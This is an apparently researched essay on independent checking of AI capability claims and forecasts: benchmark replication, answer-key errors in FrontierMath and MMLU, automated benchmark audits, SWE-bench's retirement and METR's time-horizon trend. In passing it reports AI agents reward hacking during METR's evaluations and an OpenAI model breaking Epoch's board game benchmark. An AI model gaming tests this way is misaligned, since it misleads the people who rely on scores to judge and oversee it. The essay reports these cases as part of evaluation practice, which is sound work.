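# Independent stress-testing of AI forecasts and capability claims: who should fund it and what measurement infrastructure it needs

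## AI capability claims and forecasts, and who checks them now

In independent stress-testing of artificial intelligence (AI), outsiders test whether a published statement about AI still holds under different data, settings or assumptions. These statements include capability claims, which describe what an AI system can do now and are usually based on a test score or demonstration, and forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do later, and when. Governments, investors and AI companies act on both. Most of the numbers come from the companies or from a few small teams.

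The Chinese company Z.ai described its model GLM-5.2 as the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then ran its own tests. CAISI (2026) agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but found that it trailed the best American systems and performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

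A lot of money depends on such findings. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion at its stock-market listing to $65 billion on 17 July 2026, about 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million. Investors paying that price are betting on what the company's models can do now and will do later. The findings also matter to Washington. Chow reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) that China's advances had left American AI policy at a crossroads. People judge the size of those advances in large part by test scores.

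Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used an AI forecast to argue for a more flexible EU budget. In May 2025 she told a budget conference that the EU had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected this "already next year" (Strupczewski, 2025, *Next EU budget must be more flexible, have new revenues*, Reuters). She argued that the current budget had tied up 90% of its 1.2 trillion euros in advance, and that the budget for 2028 to 2034 would have to respond faster. She also cited floods, heat waves and geopolitical tension, so her case for flexibility did not depend on the forecast. The Commission later adopted a 2 trillion euro proposal, which she called "more flexible" in *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*.

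Critics soon questioned where the forecast came from. An Irish civil liberties group traced it to statements by the heads of Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI, which it said were motivated by profit, according to The National (2025). RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reported that more than 70 AI scientists had asked von der Leyen to retract the forecast and look for impartial evidence. More than 200 had signed by the time Shrishak and Birhane (2025) argued that the Commission's AI Continent plan also contained similar speculation. AI systems advanced a great deal during 2026, and the forecast now looks more plausible than the signatories expected. But whether or not it was right, the Commission had no independent reason to believe it if it rested on what chief executives had said.

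### How a test score comes about

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. The score depends on the model's ability, but also on which version of the model the tester picks, the harness (the software, prompts, tools and limits used to run the model on the benchmark) and what the tester counts as a success.

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research organisation, describes how it tests AI models on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates as it measures new ones. Staff first connect the model to software that gives it tools and manages its step-by-step work. They try it on a small development set of tasks, choose the setup that suits it and fix spurious failures. They then move to a larger, separate test set and run each task six times independently, for a total of about 1,000 runs.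 Each run has a cap on time and on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Afterwards, staff check whether the model had enough tokens and look for reward hacks, which are runs that earned points without doing the task properly. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, several people review them, and some scores change. The runs need about a day in theory, but things break, and the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

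A change at any of these steps can change the score. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta entered an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on a public leaderboard. Meta had optimised that version for conversational style, and it differed substantially from the one the public could download. They also cite research showing that developers frequently report scores from nonstandard prompts, and that outside testers often get substantially lower scores.

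METR has tested how sensitive its estimates are to such changes. It enlarged its task set, moved from in-house software to Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and then remeasured 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. METR (2026) reported that the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error. This is reassuring about the method, though METR produced both sets of figures. Some of the remaining models were no longer publicly available, so nobody outside the companies that made them can repeat those measurements.

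Several widely quoted figures are less direct than raw scores. A time horizon is how long humans take to complete tasks that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which estimated a time horizon of about 110 minutes for the leading models of the day. The measure describes how hard the tasks are, though people often misread it as how long a system can work alone. A capability index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. Using such an index, CAISI (2026) placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. A forecasting model uses explicit calculations to turn assumptions about AI into predicted dates or rates.

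### What goes wrong with the scores

MMLU, a benchmark that tests expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects, illustrates a common fault called saturation. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates models. In 2020 GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and after that many leading models scored in the high 80s, within a few points of each other.

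MMLU may also have suffered from contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. When researchers hid answer options from the questions and asked GPT-4 to supply them, it got 57% right, which would be difficult for someone who had never seen the questions. Sarma and colleagues treat the result as grounds for concern. It does not prove contamination, since a well-informed person will sometimes guess the missing option.

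Even a fresh, clean benchmark can mislead if it lacks construct validity, that is, if it does not measure the ability people think it measures. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can grade them. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR scored the work as a whole instead of by automatic checks. A long time horizon on tidy tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would do an ordinary job.

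Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles meant to resist memorisation, are also hard to interpret. By February 2026 the best score was about 85%, and Sarma and colleagues could not say whether models had become better at abstract reasoning or better at that style of puzzle. Their review is careful, but it is not consistently up to date with the scores, since a later table still describes leading models as well below expert level on the same benchmark.

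### The RAND diagnosis

The RAND review describes the infrastructure for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI) as immature. It defines AGI mainly as AI that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Single teams or individuals produced the influential forecasting models, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test other assumptions. These checks matter because the forecasts are so sensitive to their assumptions. In Biological Anchors, a 2020 model that starts from estimates of the computation done by brains and by evolution, modest changes to those estimates can move the predicted date by decades.

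Sarma and colleagues cite thoughtful critics of Biological Anchors, but they find that scrutiny of it has not been systematic. They find none of what would normally follow a critique, such as rival models, rebuilt versions and a body of people who know where the weak points are.

Forecasts of AGI also can't be scored for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, because AGI is a one-time event that had not happened when the review appeared. Looser predictions have a poor record. An analysis of 95 of them found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failures. Forecasters can build a good record on short-term, well-specified questions, but that record may not carry over to a vague question about a distant date. Forecasts also depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave 2047 as the median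 date for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Leading benchmarks that might serve as a substitute often saturate within two years of release. The review describes contamination and saturation as structural problems that will eventually cause any fixed test to fail. It also raises concerns about independence, citing among other cases OpenAI's late-disclosed funding of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

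Two of their recommendations concern outside testing. The first is to make independent stress-testing of influential forecasting models a permanent institution. Reviewers would challenge the core assumptions, publish sensitivity analyses (changing a model's assumptions one at a time to see how much its output changes) and compare predictions with events. They would also build competing models with a different structure, because several forecasts that agree may share a blind spot. The second is to fund continuing capability evaluation outside the leading AI companies. Evaluators would keep writing new tests, withhold some test items from developers and track how systems perform on real tasks over time.

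Sarma and colleagues want AI forecasts to receive the same scrutiny as climate modelling, intelligence forecasting and macroeconomic projection. Economic modelling has competing research groups, national agencies and decades of refinement, and intelligence analysts have found it useful to assign colleagues to argue against a leading assessment. The comparison works well for these practices but less well for feedback, because an economic forecaster learns within a year or two how far off the last projection was, and an AGI forecaster does not. Sarma and colleagues accept this, and say the field looks more like early climate projection or pandemic planning, where the stakes are high and the relevant events are too rare for forecasters to learn much from them.

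Their review synthesises published work without a systematic search. Language models drafted most of the prose, which the human authors then checked and revised. RAND, which wrote the review, is also on its list of organisations whose evaluation work governments and philanthropists should expand, so it could benefit from that recommendation. These limitations do not make the review's diagnosis wrong.

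### Would the institutions come too late?

Some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years of early 2026. Sarma and colleagues concede that if these leaders are right, most of the proposed research will not matter, because AGI will arrive before the institutions are ready. But they argue that building forecasting infrastructure unnecessarily is a far smaller mistake than failing to build it when it is needed.

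The review gives no figures for either cost, and it warns elsewhere that this kind of reasoning, pushed far enough, can justify almost any precautionary spending. The answer is also persuasive only to people who are unsure when AGI will arrive. Someone confident that it is two years away should spend the money on whatever can be working by then.

Some testing can produce results much sooner than that. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. While the weights were still unpublished, the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, already had preliminary results on the model's hacking ability (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They placed it significantly below the most recent frontier models with strong cyber capabilities. The objection that the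 programme would come too late is stronger against its forecasting half, because a track record takes years to build.

### Who checks now

Only a few organisations regularly check AI capability claims and forecasts. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks computing power and benchmark results and created the FrontierMath benchmark. It also republishes other people's measurements. The figures in its *METR Time Horizons* come directly from METR's analysis, so finding the same number in both places is not independent confirmation.

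METR measures time horizons and, increasingly, examines AI companies from the inside. In October 2026 it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, which have given it model access and tokens. Its capacity is limited, and it warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

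The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI test models for their governments. University groups build benchmarks and rerun other people's. The forecasting website Metaculus pools predictions and publishes its track record, and the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly questions the same panel of experts. Individual critics do much of the remaining checking, often unpaid and on blogs.

Outsiders check AI claims and forecasts in several ways. Some rerun published benchmarks or look for errors in the questions, and others reanalyse the data behind trend charts. Critics of forecasting models examine the calculations in detail and score any predictions that have come due. Researchers also run controlled experiments on how AI affects people's work, and use software to check AI-written proofs line by line. A few testers have access inside AI companies, where they can examine evidence that the public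 never sees.

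## Repeating published benchmark tests and checking the tests for errors

A published score can mislead because the tester ran the benchmark in an unusual way or because the benchmark itself contains mistakes. Outsiders can detect unusual runs by replicating the result, which means running the same test again to see whether they get the same score. To find mistakes in the benchmark, they have to check its questions, answer keys and grading software item by item.

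### Do the companies' scores hold up?

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers. Most developers publish a score on it, and it is cheap to run. For each of eight developers, Epoch AI took the best model it had tested and compared the published score with the score from its own test.

| Model | Published score (%) | Independent score (%) | Gap (points) |
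|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Mistral had published no GPQA score for its model, so the table uses another tester's figure that the company endorsed.

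None of the gaps is statistically significant. Maverick's gap is the largest in a developer's favour, and chance would produce a gap of that size about a third of the time. Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. A developer could also raise its score by asking each question many times and submitting the most common answer, but there was no evidence of that.

The comparison is not precise enough to rule out mild inflation. The independent scores have standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer could have added roughly four to six points to its score before the difference became statistically significant. The published figure is higher in six of the eight cases, but if either figure were equally likely to be higher, chance alone would produce six or more such cases about one time in seven.

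Outside testers used to have more trouble reproducing published scores. Mai and Liang found in 2024 that they often got much lower scores than developers had published. In one example from around the same time, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI measured 55%, plus or minus 3 points, and attributed the difference to settings that Anthropic had not reported.

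Both findings can be right. Older models were sensitive to how testers phrased questions, so a developer that had found a good prompt could get a higher score than an outsider using a standard one. According to Epoch AI, the prompt typically makes little difference when modern reasoning models take simple tests such as GPQA Diamond. The newer comparison also covers only each developer's strongest model on one multiple-choice benchmark, which is about the easiest case to replicate.

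### The o3 score on FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a harder case, consists of unpublished mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) introduced the benchmark in *FrontierMath* that November. None of the six leading models they tested could solve more than 2% of it. In December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 25%.

In *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an employee of the European AI Office, writing in a personal capacity, recalls being "really freaked out" by o3's score. The employee asked Elliot Glazer, the benchmark's lead mathematician, about it. Glazer was also shocked and expected o3 to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

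OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch ran it on FrontierMath and got about 10%.

The released model was a different version from the one OpenAI had tested in December. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives other possible reasons why the two organisations' results differ. OpenAI may have used a more powerful internal harness or more computation on each problem. It also ran its tests on an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290. Epoch had no part in OpenAI's runs, so it could not work out how much each factor contributed.

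A smaller model, o3-mini, had shown a similar gap before o3 came out. OpenAI reported a score of 32%, but the model scored 11% in Epoch's harness, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. The essay concluded that people had read too much into the December announcement.

OpenAI's 25% may well be accurate for the December model with a strong harness and plenty of computing power. But people reading the announcement could not tell how much the score depended on those things, and the model that customers got four months later scored much lower under ordinary test conditions.

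### How settings move a score

Even a simple test requires the tester to make choices. Epoch AI found that four public software packages that run GPQA Diamond differed in their prompts, their background instructions to the model and their default temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. When it tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so differences of that size can be chance, and repeated runs with identical software varied about as much.

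Settings matter much more when the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects, in which the agent has to change the code so that it passes a set of tests. Switching harnesses changed GPT-5's result by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15%. A change of harness can therefore look like half a year of progress, since the best score on the benchmark rose from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

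No choice of harness is neutral. A standard harness makes models easier to compare but may lower some models' scores. To find the most a model can do, a tester should use a leading commercial product such as Claude Code, but the result then partly reflects the product. A tester who tunes the harness separately for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark.

An outside tester also needs access to the model, which for open-weight models usually means paying a hosting company to run it. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and found that every model's score varied with the host. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers. On Amazon Bedrock, gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels of reasoning effort because the setting never reached the model. The experiment somewhat exaggerates the problem, since it counted requests that kept failing as wrong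 answers, and Epoch normally resolves such errors before publishing a score. Still, hosts handled newer models noticeably worse than established ones, and the newer models are the ones people most want independent scores for.

These errors can make an outside score too low, which is unfair to the developer. In July 2025 the model Grok 4 scored 2% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Connection errors or timeouts affected eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI generally marked those as incorrect. OpenAI also had technical trouble when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, and ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because it could not get the rest to work on its infrastructure.

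Two runs can also get the same score by solving different sets of problems. GPT-5 Pro was tested twice on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, once through its web app and once in Epoch AI's usual harness. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that the model solved six of the 48 problems each time, but eight different problems across both runs. The matching totals are therefore weaker evidence than they seem about whether the model can solve a particular kind of problem.

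When an outsider's score is lower than the developer's, the developer may have made its model look better than it is, or the outsider may have failed to get the model's best performance. Outsiders can usually tell which only if both sides publish their settings and the model's answers.

### Choosing which model to enter

The gap between Meta's published GPQA score for Llama 4 Maverick and the score from the repeated test was well within what chance could explain. But Meta had entered a special version of the same model on a public leaderboard, which shows that a developer can report one benchmark accurately and still mislead people with another.

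Meta's Llama 4 Maverick got its rank on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. An outsider who tried to replicate that rank with the downloadable version would have been testing a different model.

Singh and colleagues examined the same leaderboard in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They found that some developers could test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked best. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before the Llama 4 release.

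This practice raises scores even if nobody tunes anything. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good and each one's score includes independent random error. The best of the 27 scores will then be about two standard errors too high on average. In practice the versions differ, and a developer can also learn from the votes what sort of answer people prefer. Rerunning the published entry might show that part of its score was luck, but it would not reveal how many other versions the developer had tried. To deal with that, the leaderboard has to publish every entry or limit how many a developer can make.

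### The errors in FrontierMath

All of these comparisons depend on the questions and answer keys being correct. FrontierMath had better quality control than most benchmarks, but some of its questions or answer keys were still wrong.

More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the FrontierMath benchmark. Expert reviewers checked every problem for correctness and ambiguity, and each problem needed an answer that software could verify, such as a large whole number. Besiroglu and colleagues then had a random sample reviewed again and found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting. They considered this error rate comparable to that of other major benchmarks, and said they would expand the reviews and their rewards for people who found errors.

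Later estimates were slightly higher. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* gives an estimate of 7% for the original release. By the time of that analysis, the staff knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, but the author assumed 10% to be safe.

More errors turned up as models improved. In January 2026 Epoch corrected two of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. One had a faulty grader, and after fixing it Epoch could give several versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 credit for answers they had already submitted. The other had a mistake in the problem statement. One of the public sample problems also contained a mistake. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, but its author had meant to ask a different one.

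Epoch AI then used AI systems to help review the whole benchmark. On 11 May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch said it believed most of the flags were valid and that people would check them before it released new scores.

The final count was higher still, at 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. Version 2 came out on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 12 in Tier 4. Epoch also removed five problems from Tiers 1 to 3 and seven from Tier 4, which left 338 in the benchmark. The error rate was about eight times what the second review had suggested in 2024.

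Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". Models ranked in a similar order on the corrected version, but all scored higher. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. On the old version, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 38% and 19%. Claude Fable 5 is a much newer and stronger model, but some of the difference comes from repairing the test.

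So the errors mattered little for deciding which of two models was better at mathematics, but they mattered more for estimating how far the models still had to go on FrontierMath. The analysis that assumed a 10% error rate had estimated that the models of the time could score at most 70%, and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably too hard for them. Since 42% of the problems had errors, those errors could account for all of the missing 30 percentage points.

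Episodes like this are one reason to avoid answer keys where possible. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark without an answer key, in which software checks proofs of open problems.

### Auditing many benchmarks at once

Human experts are too slow and expensive to check every benchmark this way. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks came from the release announcements of recent leading models, and the rest came from papers at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

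One agent downloads a benchmark's files and puts them into a common format. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, then reads each task and looks for faults in the instructions, computer environment or grading. The instructions might require sorted records when the grader accepts only one order. The environment might lack a program the task requires. Or the grader might fail a correct program because its output lacks an invisible line break at the end. The second agent must cite the files that support each finding. It rates a fault as minor if someone with enough expertise could work around it, or major if it makes the task unsolvable.

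The auditor found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. Major faults were least common in mathematics (13.2% of tasks) and coding (14.1%). They were most common in medicine (41.5%) and AI safety (42.2%), where grading often depends on a scoring guide or another language model's judgement. The high fault rate in AI safety is a problem for governments, which have particular reason to care about safety scores.

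These rates are rough. When Wang and colleagues had people check 56 of the major findings, 73% were fully right and 91% at least partly right. If 73% held across all the benchmarks, the share of tasks with major faults would fall to about 19%. But the auditor also misses faults. It found 14 of the 21 that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents on command-line work, had independently fixed. It had recordings of agent runs for that benchmark, but for most of the audit it had only the task files. On the benchmarks where the researchers tried both methods, the files alone revealed on average only about half of the major faults that the recorded runs did.

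Terminal-Bench 2 had faults even though its makers had been careful. Gabor points out in *Every Benchmark is Broken* that each task had received an average of three hours of human review. The maintainers still proposed changes to 22 tasks afterwards.

Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed rank. The increase may be circular, because an auditor that sees agents fail a task may be quicker to call it faulty, and removing tasks that agents fail always raises the average. Wang and colleagues tested for this and report that the agents' failures did not drive the additional findings.

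Stanford AI Lab describes a method for finding faulty questions that starts with a table of many models' results on every question. Models with high overall scores should do better on a sound question than models with low scores, so if they tend to do worse, the answer key may be wrong. The method also looks for pairs of questions where models that get one right tend to get the other wrong. A language model then reads the question, the official answer and a few of the models' answers, and gives an opinion, which human experts check.

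The researchers first tried the statistics on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems in which people had already found 88 invalid questions out of 997. They then applied the method to nine benchmarks, including medical questions and Thai school exams. On the benchmark where it worked best, experts confirmed 84% of the questions it flagged. Many of the faults in GSM8K were trivial, such as marking "$4.00" wrong because the expected answer was "4". Such faults can still affect rankings. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after the researchers revised the benchmark.

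The statistical part of the method assumes that a benchmark measures one ability, so models that do well on one question should tend to do well on the others. A good question about something unusual could therefore look faulty, which is one reason the method leaves the final decision to people.

Even the most familiar benchmarks still contain errors. Wang and colleagues cite a study of MMLU, a benchmark from 2020, that found errors in 6.49% of the items it checked. On 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder published another check, covered in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and examined 69 disputed ones. The answer key was wrong for 63 of them, and the answer the models shared was correct in 61 cases.

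Checks like these now cost little money because models have become good enough to correct the tests. But models can share a misconception, so an audit that relied on them alone might replace a correct answer with a common wrong one. People still need to check at least a sample.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove impossible tasks from an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench. The new version became one of the most widely reported tests of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using it and advised others to do the same.

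Progress on the benchmark had slowed, so OpenAI audited 27.6% of the tasks, choosing ones that models often failed, to find out whether the models or the tasks were at fault. It reported that the tests rejected working solutions in at least 59.4% of the audited tasks. It also concluded that models had seen some of the problems during training, so a higher score might partly reflect memorization.

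The 59.4% applies only to the roughly 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it had picked as the most likely to be faulty. About 82 of them were flawed, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks had bad tests. If no correct solution could pass those tests, even a perfect programmer would score no more than about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

OpenAI had an interest in the verdict because its models compete on SWE-bench Verified, but outside evidence supports the verdict. Wang and colleagues had people check 25 of the major faults that their auditor reported in the benchmark, and the checkers judged 92% of these findings fully correct. Without access to OpenAI's post, the auditor had also flagged both tasks that OpenAI gave as examples. An earlier study that Wang and colleagues cite found the opposite problem in 5.2% of the tasks, whose tests were too weak to catch a wrong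 solution.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and found that about 30% of the public tasks were broken, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

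If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests may be so weak that wrong solutions pass, or models may correctly guess requirements that the instructions leave out, or they may have memorized the original code. In any of these cases, part of the 80.3% does not reflect the ability to solve a properly specified problem. OpenAI recommended the benchmark before carrying out the audit that would have revealed this.

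### Keeping track of faulty benchmarks

Evidence about whether a benchmark is sound is scattered across papers, company blogs and update notes, and many people who rely on the scores will never search for it. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the Stanford researchers, says that mistakes in benchmarks have "a huge influence on the industry". Developers use scores to decide where to put money and research effort, and faulty scores can lead them to back the weaker model (Stanford University, 2025).

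In October 2026 Epoch launched Benchmark Reviews, an auditing programme that Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. It labels each benchmark it reviews "verified", "flawed" or "not enough information". The third label is useful because it keeps benchmarks that could not be checked from being mistaken for verified ones.

Epoch knows from FrontierMath how an expert-reviewed benchmark can go wrong. It also makes benchmarks that compete for attention with the ones it reviews, and someone else will need to review its own. The newsletter announcing the programme also reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had found a creative way to break Epoch's board game benchmark.

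The labels will also go out of date. A benchmark correctly labeled verified one year may leak into training data the next, and better models may find errors that the reviewers missed, as happened with FrontierMath.

### Whether a correct score measures the right thing

If an outsider reruns a test, gets the same result and finds no mistakes in the questions, the score is correct, but it may still be a poor measure of the ability people are interested in. Epoch's replication confirms to within a few points that GPT-5 gets about 85% on GPQA Diamond. It doesn't show how useful GPT-5 would be to a working chemist, who seldom gets to choose from four answers. The corrected FrontierMath has the same limitation. Its problems have definite answers that software can check, while much of a mathematician's work is deciding which questions to ask and explaining why something is true.

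*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed the construct validity of language-model benchmarks in 445 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, with 29 experts taking part. Almost all of the papers had a weakness in at least one area, according to The Decoder's *Most LLM benchmarks are flawed, casting doubt on AI progress metrics*. That is a mild criticism, because the review covered every stage from the definition of the ability being tested to each paper's conclusions, and few papers in any field would pass such a broad review without a fault.

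The recommendations in *Measuring what Matters* are more useful than the headline. Some overlap with checks that outsiders already make, such as preparing for contamination, comparing models with proper statistics and analysing models' errors. The others are mainly for benchmark designers, who should define the ability they mean to test, keep other abilities from affecting the score, choose tasks that represent the ability fairly and give evidence that the test measures it. If the designers have never defined the ability, an auditor who corrects every answer in the key still can't tell whether the score measures it.

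*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 earlier studies of benchmarking and reaches a similar conclusion. It covers contamination, poor documentation, developers who game the results, and a commercial culture that rewards the top score. It warns against trusting benchmarks too much at a time when regulators are starting to rely on them more.

Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but thinks they are fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). The record so far partly supports both views. Epoch repaired FrontierMath within about a month of announcing that a third of it looked faulty, and automated audits can now cover thousands of tasks. Establishing construct validity will take longer because it requires evidence from outside the benchmark, such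 as comparisons of models' scores with how well they do the work the benchmark is supposed to represent.

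## Reanalysing the chart of how long a task AI can complete

METR's time horizon ties benchmark results to how long people take to do the same tasks. METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date, and the chart has become some of the best-known evidence about the speed of AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the chart helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

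METR publishes its analysis code and raw results, so outsiders can redo the calculation without paying for new tests. Several did so in 2026.

### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. Typically about four people attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable timings, for example because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead.

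AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and software marks every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a human, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The term h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is one half.

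Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. At 80% success, p / (1 − p) is 4, so the task must be ln(4) / β doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. If the slope β is 0.6 per doubling, that is about 2.3 doublings, which makes the 80% horizon roughly a fifth of the 50% one. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would then have an 80% horizon of about two hours. The result depends heavily on the slope. With a slope of 1, the same model's 80% horizon would be nearly four hours.

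The 80% figure is therefore not a separate measurement. METR (2026) acknowledges that its curve has too few adjustable parameters to fit the top and bottom separately. If a model gets better at long tasks that it usually fails, the fitted curve flattens and the 80% horizon can fall.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

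### The current pace

In March 2025 METR estimated that time horizons were doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. It noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but only six data points supported that, according to *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*. After METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the same post put growth at about ten times a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months.

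METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

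The time horizon of any single model is much less certain than the trend across models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, discusses the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks were that long, experts had guessed how long many of them would take a human, and the model could already complete most of the suite. In May 2026 METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time.

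The choice of statistical method also matters more as models fail fewer of the tasks. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models, and some fell by as much as 20%. Earlier models' horizons changed less.

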